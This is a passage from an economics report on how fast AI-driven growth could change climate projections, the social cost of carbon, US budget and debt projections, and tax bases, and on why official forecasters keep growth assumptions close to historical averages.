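In the RFF projections, world income per person grows by a median of 0.88 percent a year between 2020 and 2300, with a 90 percent range of 0.17 to 2.7 percent. Over the whole period, average income would multiply by about 12 at the median rate, 1.6 at the low end of the range and 1,700 at the high end. The median rate is far below the growth rate in SSP5, although the two cover different periods and growth in the RFF projections slows over time.

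The published questionnaire has no question about AI. Experts could choose the causes of fast and slow growth from a list or add their own, and for fast growth they most often named rapid technological progress. They probably had AI partly in mind, but they answered before the release of ChatGPT. They thought sustained growth above 4 percent was highly unlikely, though not impossible.

Rennert and colleagues excluded one expert's answers because they allowed for events that would end global civilisation. They said such events were outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions behind US federal policy analysis, and that including them distorted the combined results. This choice is defensible for pricing carbon, but it means the projections omit, by design, one of the two extreme outcomes in the Dallas Fed's chart, and they give almost no weight to the other.

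A large AI boom could still leave average growth over 280 years within the RFF range. If income grew by 10 percent a year for 30 years and then by 1 percent a year for 250, the average would be about 1.9 percent, well within that range. The boom would be more visible over shorter periods, with growth from 2020 averaging 10 percent a year to 2050 and about 4.3 percent to 2100. At both dates, the projections give more weight to the statistical model of past growth than to the experts.

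Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) also found wide uncertainty in an earlier survey, which asked economists for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth in six groups of countries. The median forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, this implies a chance of well under 1 percent that growth will average 5 percent or more. The experts' range was wider than that of the SSPs, and it produced a wider range of emissions in DICE. They noted that this uncertainty also matters for US social insurance.

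### What growth of 5 or 10 percent would do

Suppose world income per person grows by 2, 5 or 10 percent a year for 50 years, with a constant population and carbon per dollar of output falling by 2 percent a year. Rennert and colleagues' preferred discount rate is:

*discount rate = 0.2 percent + 1.24 × growth of income per person*

Now take a climate loss that would cost $1 at today's incomes and that rises in proportion to income.

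| Growth per person, % a year | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after 50 years (today = 1) | 2.7 | 11.5 | 117 |
| Emissions after 50 years (today = 1) | 1.0 | 4.2 | 43 |
| Discount rate, % | 2.7 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| Present value of the loss | $0.71 | $0.50 | $0.29 |
| Present value at a constant 2% rate | $1.00 | $4.26 | $43.60 |

At the growth-linked rate, the present value of the loss falls as growth rises. The loss is 117 times larger after 50 years of 10 percent growth, but the people who bear it are so rich that each dollar matters very little to them. A constant discount rate ignores their wealth and gives the loss a very large present value. This is partly why SSP5 has such a high social cost of carbon in the earlier table.

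The table leaves out the effect of extra emissions on the climate. In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming, so an additional tonne does 50 percent more damage at 3°C than at 2°C. If 5 percent growth caused that extra degree of warming, the present value in the middle column would rise from 50 to 76 cents, slightly above the figure for 2 percent growth. If better forecasting, medicine and building then reduced the damage by 40 percent, the present value would fall to about 45 cents. Plausible changes in warming and adaptation could therefore reverse the effect of growth on the social cost of carbon.

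The emissions row is the least realistic, because growth to 43 times today's emissions would exhaust fossil fuels long before the 50 years were over. To keep emissions constant, carbon emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 4.8 percent a year with 5 percent growth, and by 9.1 percent a year with 10 percent growth. An AI boom could speed up that decline through better batteries, reactors and solar cells, but it could also raise energy demand faster than clean power plants can be built.

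In RFF's separate survey of emissions experts, several thought fast growth would raise emissions until at least 2050, after which rich societies would probably eliminate them quickly. Rennert and colleagues report that the opposite argument also came up in the survey, that richer people might adapt to a hotter climate, or stop caring about it, and keep emitting.

### AI as electricity demand and AI as growth

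Research on AI and climate deals mainly with electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would more than double between 2024 and 2030, to around 945 terawatt-hours, or just under 3 percent of the world total. A forecaster can add this demand to an energy model without changing its GDP assumptions. Much less research covers the extra emissions that would result if AI made the economy larger and people built, travelled and bought more.

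In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add an AI industry to the 2023 version of DICE. The industry emits carbon, raises the growth of total factor productivity, and automates work, which shifts income from labour to capital. It also helps other industries cut emissions and reduces climate damage through better forecasts and warnings. In their first case, AI has about the same effect on growth as computers and the internet. In the second, its effect is like that of a new industrial revolution.

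| | DICE without AI | Like computers | Like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2100, % a year | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Warming by 2100, °C | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2025, weak policy | $84 | $61 | $105 |
| The same in 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,239 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2025, best policy | $69 | $53 | $36 |
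| The same in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |

The emissions and warming figures assume weak climate policy. "Best policy" means the carbon tax that maximises welfare in the model.

Faster growth from AI can raise or lower the social cost of carbon, depending on climate policy. In the industrial revolution case, the 2025 figure is a quarter higher than without AI if climate policy stays weak, but about half as high with the best policy. A well-designed carbon tax prevents most of the extra warming, and the main remaining effects are probably that future people are richer and better protected. Without such a tax, the extra warming outweighs these effects. By 2100, a fast-growing economy needs a higher carbon tax even under the best policy.

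In the computer-like case, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes a year to emissions by 2100, and faster growth in the rest of the economy adds 12.8 billion. In the industrial revolution case, computing adds 40.4 billion and growth only 21.2 billion, partly because investors move money out of other industries and into AI. A study of data centres that held GDP constant would therefore miss more than half of the gross increase in the first case and about a third in the second. AI also helps other industries avoid emissions, which offsets some of the gross increase.

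The computing figure for the industrial revolution case is hard to believe, though. Ye and colleagues start from AI emissions of 0.22 billion tonnes in 2020, so 40 billion would be more than 180 times as much, and roughly what the whole world emits today. The figure depends on a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne and reaches only about $43 by 2100. Such a profitable industry could surely afford clean electricity, and governments would have strong reasons to require it. Even without an AI boom, emissions on the weak-policy path are 62 billion tonnes in 2100, at the very top of RFF's 90 percent range and far above its median of 17 billion, so the weak-policy results are best read as a bad case.

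AI still leaves people much better off in the main results. In the industrial revolution case, its benefits are worth a permanent 87 percent rise in consumption. Climate costs cancel about a quarter of that under weak policy and about 1 percent under the best policy. In the computer-like case, the benefits are worth only 7.6 percent of consumption, and climate costs under weak policy exceed them when the harsher of two alternative damage estimates is used.

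Climate policy also makes AI investment more attractive in the model, because less warming raises future returns on capital. In the industrial revolution case, the best rate of AI investment in 2100 is 5.1 percent of output under weak policy and 12.7 percent if governments limit warming to 2°C.

Even the industrial revolution case is moderate by the standards of the AI debate. Ye and colleagues based it on past industrial revolutions, which raised growth by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Growth reaches 4.1 percent only at the end of the century, whereas the median AI specialist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected US growth to exceed that rate by the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. The model also leaves out income distribution. A budget office could use its treatment of automation but would have to add unemployment and taxes.

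Official climate scenarios have so far assumed conventional growth. Climate modellers preparing for the IPCC's next assessment take population and income from the updated SSPs, so their models use the slower productivity growth of the 2023 revision. Central banks assess climate risk with scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, which take their underlying growth from SSP2, the pathway in which current trends continue. The 2024 edition varies climate policy and the damage from warming, but every scenario starts from the same growth trend, so a bank that runs all of them tests its loans against only one path of technological progress.

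## What budget models show when AI effects are large

Few official projections include a large AI effect, but outside economists have added one to projections of the US federal budget. In the most detailed study, AI nearly doubles total factor productivity growth for thirty years, and federal debt in 2056 is about 126 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent, still well above today's 101 percent. If the extra income went to well-paid workers as well as owners of capital, debt would be about 81 percent.

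Besides growth, such results depend on whether government spending keeps pace with the economy, whether interest rates rise, and who earns the extra income, which affects tax revenue. AI could also lengthen lives, which would raise pension and health care costs.

### Longer lives and the cost of care

The earliest of the studies, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024), concentrates on medicine. This working paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, projects the budget to 2044 and lets AI change death rates, how much health care older people use, the price of that care, and productivity. The final version (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) omits productivity and covers only Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for people over 65.

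| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates, % | Change in growth of care used, points a year | Change in growth of prices, points a year | Change in 2044 deficit, 2024 version, % of GDP | The same, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Modest gains in care | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Major gains, less care needed | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
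| Major gains, more people seek care | 3 | +1 | −1 | +1.0 | +1.6 |

In the baseline, death rates fall by 0.74 percent a year. If they fell by 3 percent a year instead, the United States would have 82 million people over 65 in 2044 rather than 73 million. That is more than twice the fastest rate of decline that the Social Security Trustees test, but death rates in Japan fell by about 6 percent a year between 1948 and 1958.

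The cost of longer lives builds slowly. In the first scenario, the deficit is higher by only 0.2 percent of GDP after ten years but by 0.9 percent of GDP after twenty, so a ten-year budget projection would show little of the increase. The projections leave out the possibility that healthier people will retire later.

The two scenarios with major medical progress differ only in how much care people use, but by 2044 their deficits differ by about 2.5 percent of GDP. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether AI will raise or lower demand for care. There is some historical reason for pessimism, since a review of earlier research they cite attributes about 35 percent of the growth in health spending to new technology, partly because it makes more conditions treatable.

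Productivity matters less. The 2024 version adds income and corporate tax revenue of 0.48 percent of GDP, about a third of what the 1990s technology boom brought in above forecasts. Without this revenue and the interest it saves, the 2044 deficit would be larger by 0.6 to 0.7 percent of GDP.

### Faster growth with fewer workers

In May 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, modelled the growth and employment effects that Harris and colleagues had largely left out. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the lab assumed productivity would grow 2.5 percent a year over the next five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade.

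| Case | Federal debt in 2035, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI boom | 118 |
| AI boom with full employment | 100 |
| AI boom with fewer workers, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 |
| AI boom with fewer workers, $42,400 a year for each displaced worker | 112 |

The smaller payment is what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the larger is what it spends per retiree. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the government could reverse the rise in debt only if it did not support displaced workers.

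Withholding support would probably save little. An extra $36,900 per displaced worker adds about 4 points to the debt ratio, so the $5,500 payment probably adds only about 0.6 points. The other 7 points or so between the second and third cases come from losing the workers' output and the tax on their wages. A government worried about debt would gain far more by getting these people back into work than by cutting their benefits.

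The fall in debt with full employment, from 118 to 100 percent of GDP, looks too large for the stated boost to growth. An extra 0.7 points of growth for five years would make the economy only about 3.5 percent bigger. The fall is more consistent with about one extra point of growth that lasts until 2035.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled a larger boom over ten years in four scenarios: a conventional productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of the three. The conventional boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion in 2036.

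According to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40*, the side effects of AI would cancel between half and two-thirds of that gain, leaving a deficit of roughly 4 to 5 percent of GDP. Bove lists the side effects in the most disruptive cases: 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, 6 million fewer workers, $60 billion in extra interest, and $350 billion in extra defence spending over the decade as countries compete for military AI.

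Three million more retirees, at $42,400 each, would cost about $130 billion a year. Adding the interest and a tenth of the defence spending brings the total to about $220 billion, only a fifth of the $1.1 trillion or more that the side effects cost. Most of the rest presumably comes from having fewer workers and from income shifting towards lightly taxed profits.

### Thirty years of faster growth

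In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) look as far ahead as 2056. Elmendorf is the former CBO director who expected a bigger AI boost than the agency does. The paper starts from CBO's long-term baseline, in which debt reaches 175 percent of GDP, and adds four scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | GDP after 30 years, compared with baseline | Workers displaced | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
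|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 | +16% | none | everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | +16% | none | richest fifth | 126 |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 | +16% | 2% | richest fifth | 126 |
| Permanent job losses | 1.0 | +35% | 6% | owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

Debt falls further when the gains go to the rich, because they pay higher tax rates. Households overall pay an average of 20.6 percent of their income in federal taxes, and the richest fifth of households pay 25.9 percent.

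The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but ends with the same debt, because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 10 percent on the ordinary return to new investment and 28 percent on other profits. They lower the average to 15 percent to allow for evasion. At 25.9 percent, the rate they use when the richest fifth gain from both work and capital, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

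Most of the improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Of the 39-point fall in debt in the first scenario, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 points, higher revenue for 2, and the combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates for 7. Social Security pensions already being paid rise only with prices, even when the economy grows faster. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as on defence, research and transport, falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by the end of the projection.

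Dynan and colleagues warn that some of these savings may not materialise. Relative to GDP, the civilian part of that spending has shown no trend for six decades, and the defence part has shown none for three. If all non-interest spending kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. In the OBR's test for Britain, most of the debt reduction likewise disappeared when spending kept pace with GDP.

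Interest rates matter less in these scenarios. Dynan and colleagues follow CBO in raising rates by roughly as much as TFP growth. Without that increase, debt would be another 12 points lower in the first scenario. They note that an AI boom might hold rates down by attracting foreign savings, or push them up through investment in computing and power plants. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the deficit would keep rising from about 6 percent of GDP even with 0.9 points of extra productivity growth for ten years, partly because of higher interest rates.

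Dynan and colleagues' third scenario probably understates the cost of job losses. They assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labour, perhaps by working longer or gaining skills, and they leave out the extra benefits that displaced workers would claim. In the Yale analysis, lost labour is the largest cost.

### How close the assumptions come to transformative AI

None of these studies appears to assume transformative growth, which for the United States would mean about 6 percent a year or more. The Yale analysis from May assumes productivity growth of 2.5 percent. In Dynan and colleagues' fastest case, GDP is 35 percent above the baseline after thirty years, which requires only one extra percentage point of growth a year.

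The 2026 study by Harris and colleagues probably models the largest boom, which they call a once-in-a-generation shock. Its budget effect, a saving of almost 5 percent of GDP, gives a rough idea of its size. Federal revenue is about 18 percent of GDP, so if the saving came from revenue alone, the economy would have to be about a quarter larger than in the baseline by 2036. That takes roughly 2.4 extra points of growth a year, for total annual growth of a little over 4 percent. The boom would have to be larger if spending rose along with the economy.

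A collapse in labour's share of income would also count as transformative, and Dynan and colleagues' last scenario comes close to one. Capital receives all the extra income, so labour's share falls from about 60 percent to 44 percent over thirty years. It ends slightly lower than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, where the fall takes four years.

### Three extra points of growth

The debt equation gives a rough estimate of debt if growth is faster than these studies assume. Suppose debt starts at 100 percent of GDP and both growth and the interest rate are 2 percent after inflation. The government collects 18 percent of GDP in tax and spends 20.5 percent before interest. The effects of growth and interest on the debt ratio cancel out, so the primary deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP adds 2.5 points to the ratio each year. After thirty years debt is 175 percent of GDP, the same as in CBO's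 baseline.

Now suppose that AI raises growth by 3 points, to 5 percent. If the interest rate stays at 2 percent, the equation becomes:

*next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × 1.02 / 1.05 + 2.5*

The other cases change the interest rate, revenue or spending.

| Growth, % a year | Interest rate, % | What else changes | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | nothing | 175 |
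| 5 | 2 | nothing | 93 |
| 5 | 5 | nothing | 175 |
| 5 | 5 | labour's share of income halves | 222 |
| 5 | 5 | labour's share halves, a quarter of spending stays on its old path | 169 |

With a fixed interest rate, faster growth nearly halves the final debt ratio. If the interest rate also rises by 3 points, all of that improvement disappears. In practice the government would keep some of it, because an existing bond keeps its rate until the government refinances it. If the average rate took ten years to catch up with growth, debt would end about 13 points lower, at 162 percent.

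In the fourth case, labour's share of income falls steadily from 60 to 30 percent. If the government taxes capital at a rate 10 percentage points lower than labour, which is close to the gap in Dynan and colleagues' rates, it loses revenue worth 3 percent of GDP by the final year (30 × 0.10). Over thirty years, the growing loss adds about 47 points to the debt. If interest rates had stayed at 2 percent, debt would have ended at 129 percent.

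The 222 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because the government in that case is much richer. GDP is 2.4 times what it would have been without the boom, and even after the loss of revenue, the government collects about twice as much tax in real terms. Debt rises only because spending has also grown to 2.4 times its baseline level.

In the last row, a quarter of spending stays at the real amount planned without the boom, and debt ends slightly below the original 175 percent. If all spending before interest stayed at that amount, the government would owe about 12 percent of GDP after the thirty years. Without the fall in labour's share, it would pay off its entire debt in that time. A government facing growth this fast could solve its debt problem, but only by leaving much of the new income unspent, which would be hard if AI had put many voters out of work.

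### Taxing an economy with little labour income

The US government depends heavily on taxing wages. Individual income taxes have brought in 52 percent of its revenue this fiscal year and corporate taxes about 6 percent, according to Bove. Individual income taxes also cover dividends and capital gains, but often at lower rates. The top rate is 37 percent on wages and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Much capital is also held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which get favourable tax treatment.

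A second Yale analysis, published in July by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, estimates how much a falling labour share would reduce federal revenue in a boom. If GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and labour's share falls, revenue in 2030 is $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, higher than in CBO's baseline. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Even the larger gain would equal about a fifth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects that year.

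Some economists think fears for the tax base are premature. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026) built a simple model of how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue fell. The foundation considers such a fall highly unlikely because displaced workers have found new jobs after earlier waves of technology, and it advises against redesigning taxes in advance.

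With the tax rates in the worked example, an AI boom that made the economy 5 percent larger would bring in no extra revenue if labour's share fell by about 9 percentage points. If the economy grew 5 percent a year for thirty years, revenue would rise in real terms even if labour's share fell to zero. ITIF's historical argument is reasonable for AI that leaves people plenty of other work, but it would fail for AI that could also do the new jobs.

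Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider that more extreme economy. In the first stage they describe, AI displaces human labour and governments may have to rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax applies to spending whether the money comes from wages, investments or government benefits. If consumption is two-thirds of GDP, a tax of about 4.5 percent on all of it would replace the 3 percent of GDP lost in the worked example.

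*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) adds that governments should distinguish between AI services that people buy for themselves and AI that firms use for production. A tax on an AI tutor is a tax on consumption, while a tax on the AI that designs a factory makes investment more expensive, and part of that tax is passed on in the price of the factory's products.

In the second stage, autonomous AGI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of the economy's resources. Taxing human consumption may raise too little revenue, because humans consume only a small part of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest each year. A heavy tax gives people more now but leaves less AI capital to produce income later, so the best rate depends on how much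 people value the present over the future.

In the simplest textbook model of this kind, people take a share of the capital stock each year equal to their rate of time preference. If that share is 1 percent, and untaxed AI capital would grow by 10 percent a year, a 1 percent annual tax on the capital would let both it and the tax revenue grow by about 9 percent a year. Low tax rates could therefore support people well if the capital stock were already large and governments could still enforce the tax.

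The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that narrower taxes on AI, though more popular in current debate, would probably raise too little to change the path of the debt. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would raise costs throughout the economy. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage the use of AI, but such profits are hard to tax, and significant revenue might be years away. The Tax Policy Center would prefer governments to tax capital income in general more effectively. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, suggest that governments consider regulation, special taxes or even nationalisation if labour-replacing AI brings a few firms enormous profits.

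### The claim that AI will solve the debt

Several prominent people expect AI to make such choices unnecessary. Pringle reports that Elon Musk has called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the US debt crisis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the budget "may balance without us doing anything because there's so much growth". The Irish Times reported in August 2025 that the White House economic team was also counting on an AI productivity miracle, along with deregulation, to bring down debt.

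Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, estimates the budget effects of a boom like that of 1995 to 2005, when annual productivity growth was about one percentage point above its long-run trend. Such a boom would raise an extra $834 billion in revenue in 2036, and Riedl allows for a total gain of about $1 trillion after including modest savings in government administration. Support for displaced workers would then cost $250 billion, and interest rates 0.4 points higher would cost $240 billion. Lower borrowing would save some interest, leaving the deficit about $600 billion smaller.

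That saving is a little over an eighth of the $4.4 trillion deficit that Riedl expects in 2036 if current policies continue. It is about a fifth of the smaller deficit in CBO's baseline, which follows current law and has a deficit of 6.7 percent of GDP, or about $3.1 trillion. On either measure, another 1990s-style boom would leave a large deficit.

Musk and Amodei seem to have much faster growth in mind, so one extra percentage point is a poor test of their claim. Riedl also estimates that productivity growth would have to rise permanently from 1.5 to about 5.5 percent a year to balance the budget. Riedl calls this virtually unprecedented, but it is within the range that AI specialists discuss for rapid AI progress.

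A balanced budget is also a stricter goal than a stable debt ratio. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, productivity growth of 5.5 percent and inflation of 2 percent, the government could run a deficit of about 7 percent of GDP every year without raising the ratio. That is slightly more than CBO's projected deficit for 2036. Higher interest rates would widen the deficit, while spending that grew more slowly than the economy would narrow it.

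Riedl replies that growth this fast would itself bring steeply higher interest costs, mass displacement of workers and demands for a universal basic income, which could cost more than $1 trillion a year. After ten years of 5.5 percent productivity growth, GDP would be about 47 percent above its baseline, or roughly $68 trillion in 2036, so $1 trillion would be affordable at 1.5 percent of GDP. But it would provide only about $3,000 per American. Paying each person $12,000 would cost about $4 trillion, roughly all of the extra tax revenue, even if labour's share of income had not fallen.

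## Why official assumptions stay close to past experience

Riedl estimated the budget effects of 5.5 percent productivity growth in a single article, but no official long-range projection includes a case close to that rate. Budget offices and pension actuaries mostly assume output per hour will grow 0.8 to 1.6 percent a year in the long run, and their fastest alternatives are close to 2 percent.

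Official forecasters' methods, their legal duties and the politics of budget forecasting explain more of this caution than scepticism about AI does. Scepticism explains little of it, since CBO, the OBR and the Australian Treasury all expect AI to raise productivity.

### Methods that return to the average

Most of these bodies start from an average of past growth, which responds slowly when growth changes. Suppose productivity has grown by 1.5 percent a year for decades and AI then raises the rate to 5 percent. Ten years later, an agency that averages the past 25 years would start from 2.9 percent, and one that averages the past 50 would start from 2.2 percent. Output per hour would by then be 40 percent above a projection that assumed 1.5 percent growth.

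Agencies can adjust the average for a new technology, but they usually wait for data. US business productivity growth rose from 1.5 percent a year before 1996 to 2.9 percent in the following five years, as firms bought computers and software. In January 2001, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* raised the agency's trend for total factor productivity (TFP) growth from 1.1 to 1.5 percent. About half of that increase came from faster progress in making computers, and much of the rest came from a change in how statisticians measured prices. Investment had a larger effect, raising capital's contribution to output growth from 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. CBO's 2026 adjustment for AI was smaller, at 0.1 percentage points, but the agency made it before AI had clearly affected the productivity data.

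Long-range projections then settle at a constant growth rate. The US Trustees reach their constant rate in 2032, and the European Commission moves every member state towards a common rate. A constant is a reasonable choice because nobody knows how growth will vary in the 2070s, but it excludes any technology whose effect on growth is still building after ten or twenty years. Sensitivity tests that change the rate by a few tenths of a point are too small to account for such a technology.

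The production function also limits what these models can project. In the OBR's version, multiplying private capital by ten while holding everything else constant raises output by only 70 percent. AI that could do workers' jobs would remove that limit, but the model would project the resulting boom only if its users already expected it and entered it as faster TFP growth.

Agencies do override these methods, however, when they think the evidence is good enough. The Trustees abandoned the historical average for birth rates in 2026, so the methods alone don't explain their reluctance to do the same for productivity.

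### What legal duties require

CBO's forecast follows current law in detail. For example, the limit on the tax deduction for state and local taxes was $40,000 in 2025 and drops to $10,000 after 2029, and the forecast includes the economic effects of that drop (CBO 2025). CBO (2012) describes baselines as benchmarks for measuring policy changes and says they are "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes".

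The current-law rule does not cover technology, so CBO could assume much faster productivity growth without breaking it. But a benchmark has to be acceptable to both parties and reasonably stable, because a large change in the growth assumption would alter the estimated cost of many bills. This favours an assumption few people would dispute.

CBO and the OBR also aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that productivity will grow by 1.5 percent a year for 50 years and a 10 percent chance that it will grow by 5 percent. The median growth rate is 1.5 percent, the same as it would be without the fast case. But the probability-weighted average of output per hour after 50 years is 44 percent higher than in the slow case. Aiming for the middle is a sound rule for a baseline, but readers have to look elsewhere for unlikely outcomes with large effects.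 OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) acknowledges this, calling risk analysis "at least as important" to policymakers as the central forecast.

Actuaries are expected to use reasonable assumptions. US law requires Social Security's chief actuary to certify that the Trustees' assumptions are reasonable, and independent actuaries review the Canadian assumptions against professional standards. A reviewer can check a historical average against published data, but an assumption of 5 percent growth would rest on a judgement about what AI will be able to do, which actuaries have no special training to assess. The reasonableness standard applies to the assumptions behind the main estimates, so it would not stop an actuary from publishing a separate AI scenario labelled as illustrative.

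Agencies also have to account for their accuracy, and the tests cover short periods. British law requires the OBR to assess its past forecasts at least once a year. CBO (2025) compares its two-year and five-year economic forecasts with those of the administration and two surveys of private forecasters. Nobody can check a projection for 2075 yet, so an agency builds its reputation on forecasts over a few years. Recent trends are usually a better guide over that period than over half a century.

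### Optimism spares governments hard choices

Governments often benefit from overstating growth. If the official forecast shows the deficit disappearing within three years, a finance minister has no need to raise taxes or cut spending now. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) looked for this bias in official forecasts from 33 countries.

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by, percentage points | Budget balance forecast too high by, % of GDP |
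|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The growth errors help explain the budget errors. For each percentage point that growth fell short of the one-year forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. The bias was larger in booms, when governments tended to assume they would continue.

Budget rules seem to have worsened the optimistic bias in official forecasts. Euro area governments promised to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and Frankel found that their forecasts were even more optimistic than those of other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that broke the limit predicted every year until the 2010 crisis that they would soon comply.

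These averages probably overstate the bias in normal times, because the data come mostly from 1999 to 2011 and include a global financial crisis that few forecasters expected. The effect of the rules is harder to attribute to bad luck. Frankel reports that Chile also avoided the bias after it assigned the estimation of long-run trends to independent expert panels in 2000. Canada and New Zealand, which also export commodities, were too pessimistic about their budgets, so rising commodity prices may explain part of Chile's success.

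The US administration currently forecasts much faster GDP growth than CBO does. The White House (2026) published its budget chapter in April, covering the years to 2036. As quoted in Econbrowser's *The Troika Economic Forecast under Vought-Miran-Bessent* (2026), the chapter projects GDP growth of 3.5 percent in 2026, 3.1 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 and 2.9 percent a year after that. The average is about 3 percent, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent.

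The difference between the administration's growth assumptions and CBO's is worth $7.8 trillion in revenue over the decade, according to American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*. On the administration's assumptions, debt falls to 94 percent of GDP by 2036. With CBO's growth rate, the estimate is 120 percent in Fortune (2026) and 124 percent in CRFB's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget*. CRFB puts debt at 125 percent without the president's proposals, so the proposals reduce it by only about one point, and nearly all of the promised improvement comes from the economic forecast.

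The administration also expects lower interest rates than other forecasters do. Peterson Foundation's *The President’s Budget Doesn’t Address National Debt* puts the administration's average ten-year rate 0.5 percentage points below CBO's and 0.67 points below Blue Chip's, a survey of private forecasters. Faster growth and lower interest rates both make the budget look healthier, but they are unlikely to occur together because faster growth normally raises rates.

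AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's case for 3 percent growth, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). But Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026) explains that the forecast takes its trend from productivity growth between 1948 and 1963. Even the most optimistic official US forecast therefore uses a historical average from an unusually good period.

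Growth has so far fallen short of the forecast by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which predicted about 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026) puts growth at 2.2 percent in the 2025 fiscal year and at annual rates of 0.5 and 2.0 percent in the two quarters to March 2026. This period is too short to disprove a ten-year forecast, let alone one about AI in the 2030s.

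### Independent forecasters and the consensus

Parliaments set up independent budget offices partly to resist this kind of optimism, which gives these offices a strong reason to keep their forecasts close to others'. If CBO alone predicted a boom, its forecast would add trillions of dollars of revenue on paper for Congress, and one party would accuse it of helping the other. It would attract far less blame for a mistake that other forecasters also made.

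CBO's projections stay near the consensus. CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* describes CBO's figures as similar to those of the Federal Reserve and most outside modellers. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* finds that CBO was also fairly close to the median professional forecast in 2025. During the computing boom, too, CBO, private forecasters and the Clinton administration all raised their ten-year growth projections at about the same time.

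| Year published | CBO | Blue Chip | Clinton administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1998 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1999 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2001 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Agreement among these forecasters is weak evidence that they copied one another, because they all had the same data. About 0.3 points of the rise between 1999 and 2000 came from a revision to the GDP statistics, which had begun to count software. The OBR is also a partial counterexample, because for years it assumed faster productivity growth than most other British forecasters did, to its detriment.

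### Britain's productivity downgrade

In March 2025 the OBR conceded that productivity had repeatedly fallen short of its forecasts. Over the previous decade it had cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2 to 1.25 percent a year, according to the OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025). The Resolution Foundation dates the largest cut, of 0.6 percentage points, to November 2017. The 1.25 percent was roughly halfway between average growth in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and the decade after it, so the OBR still assumed a partial return to the pre-crisis rate.

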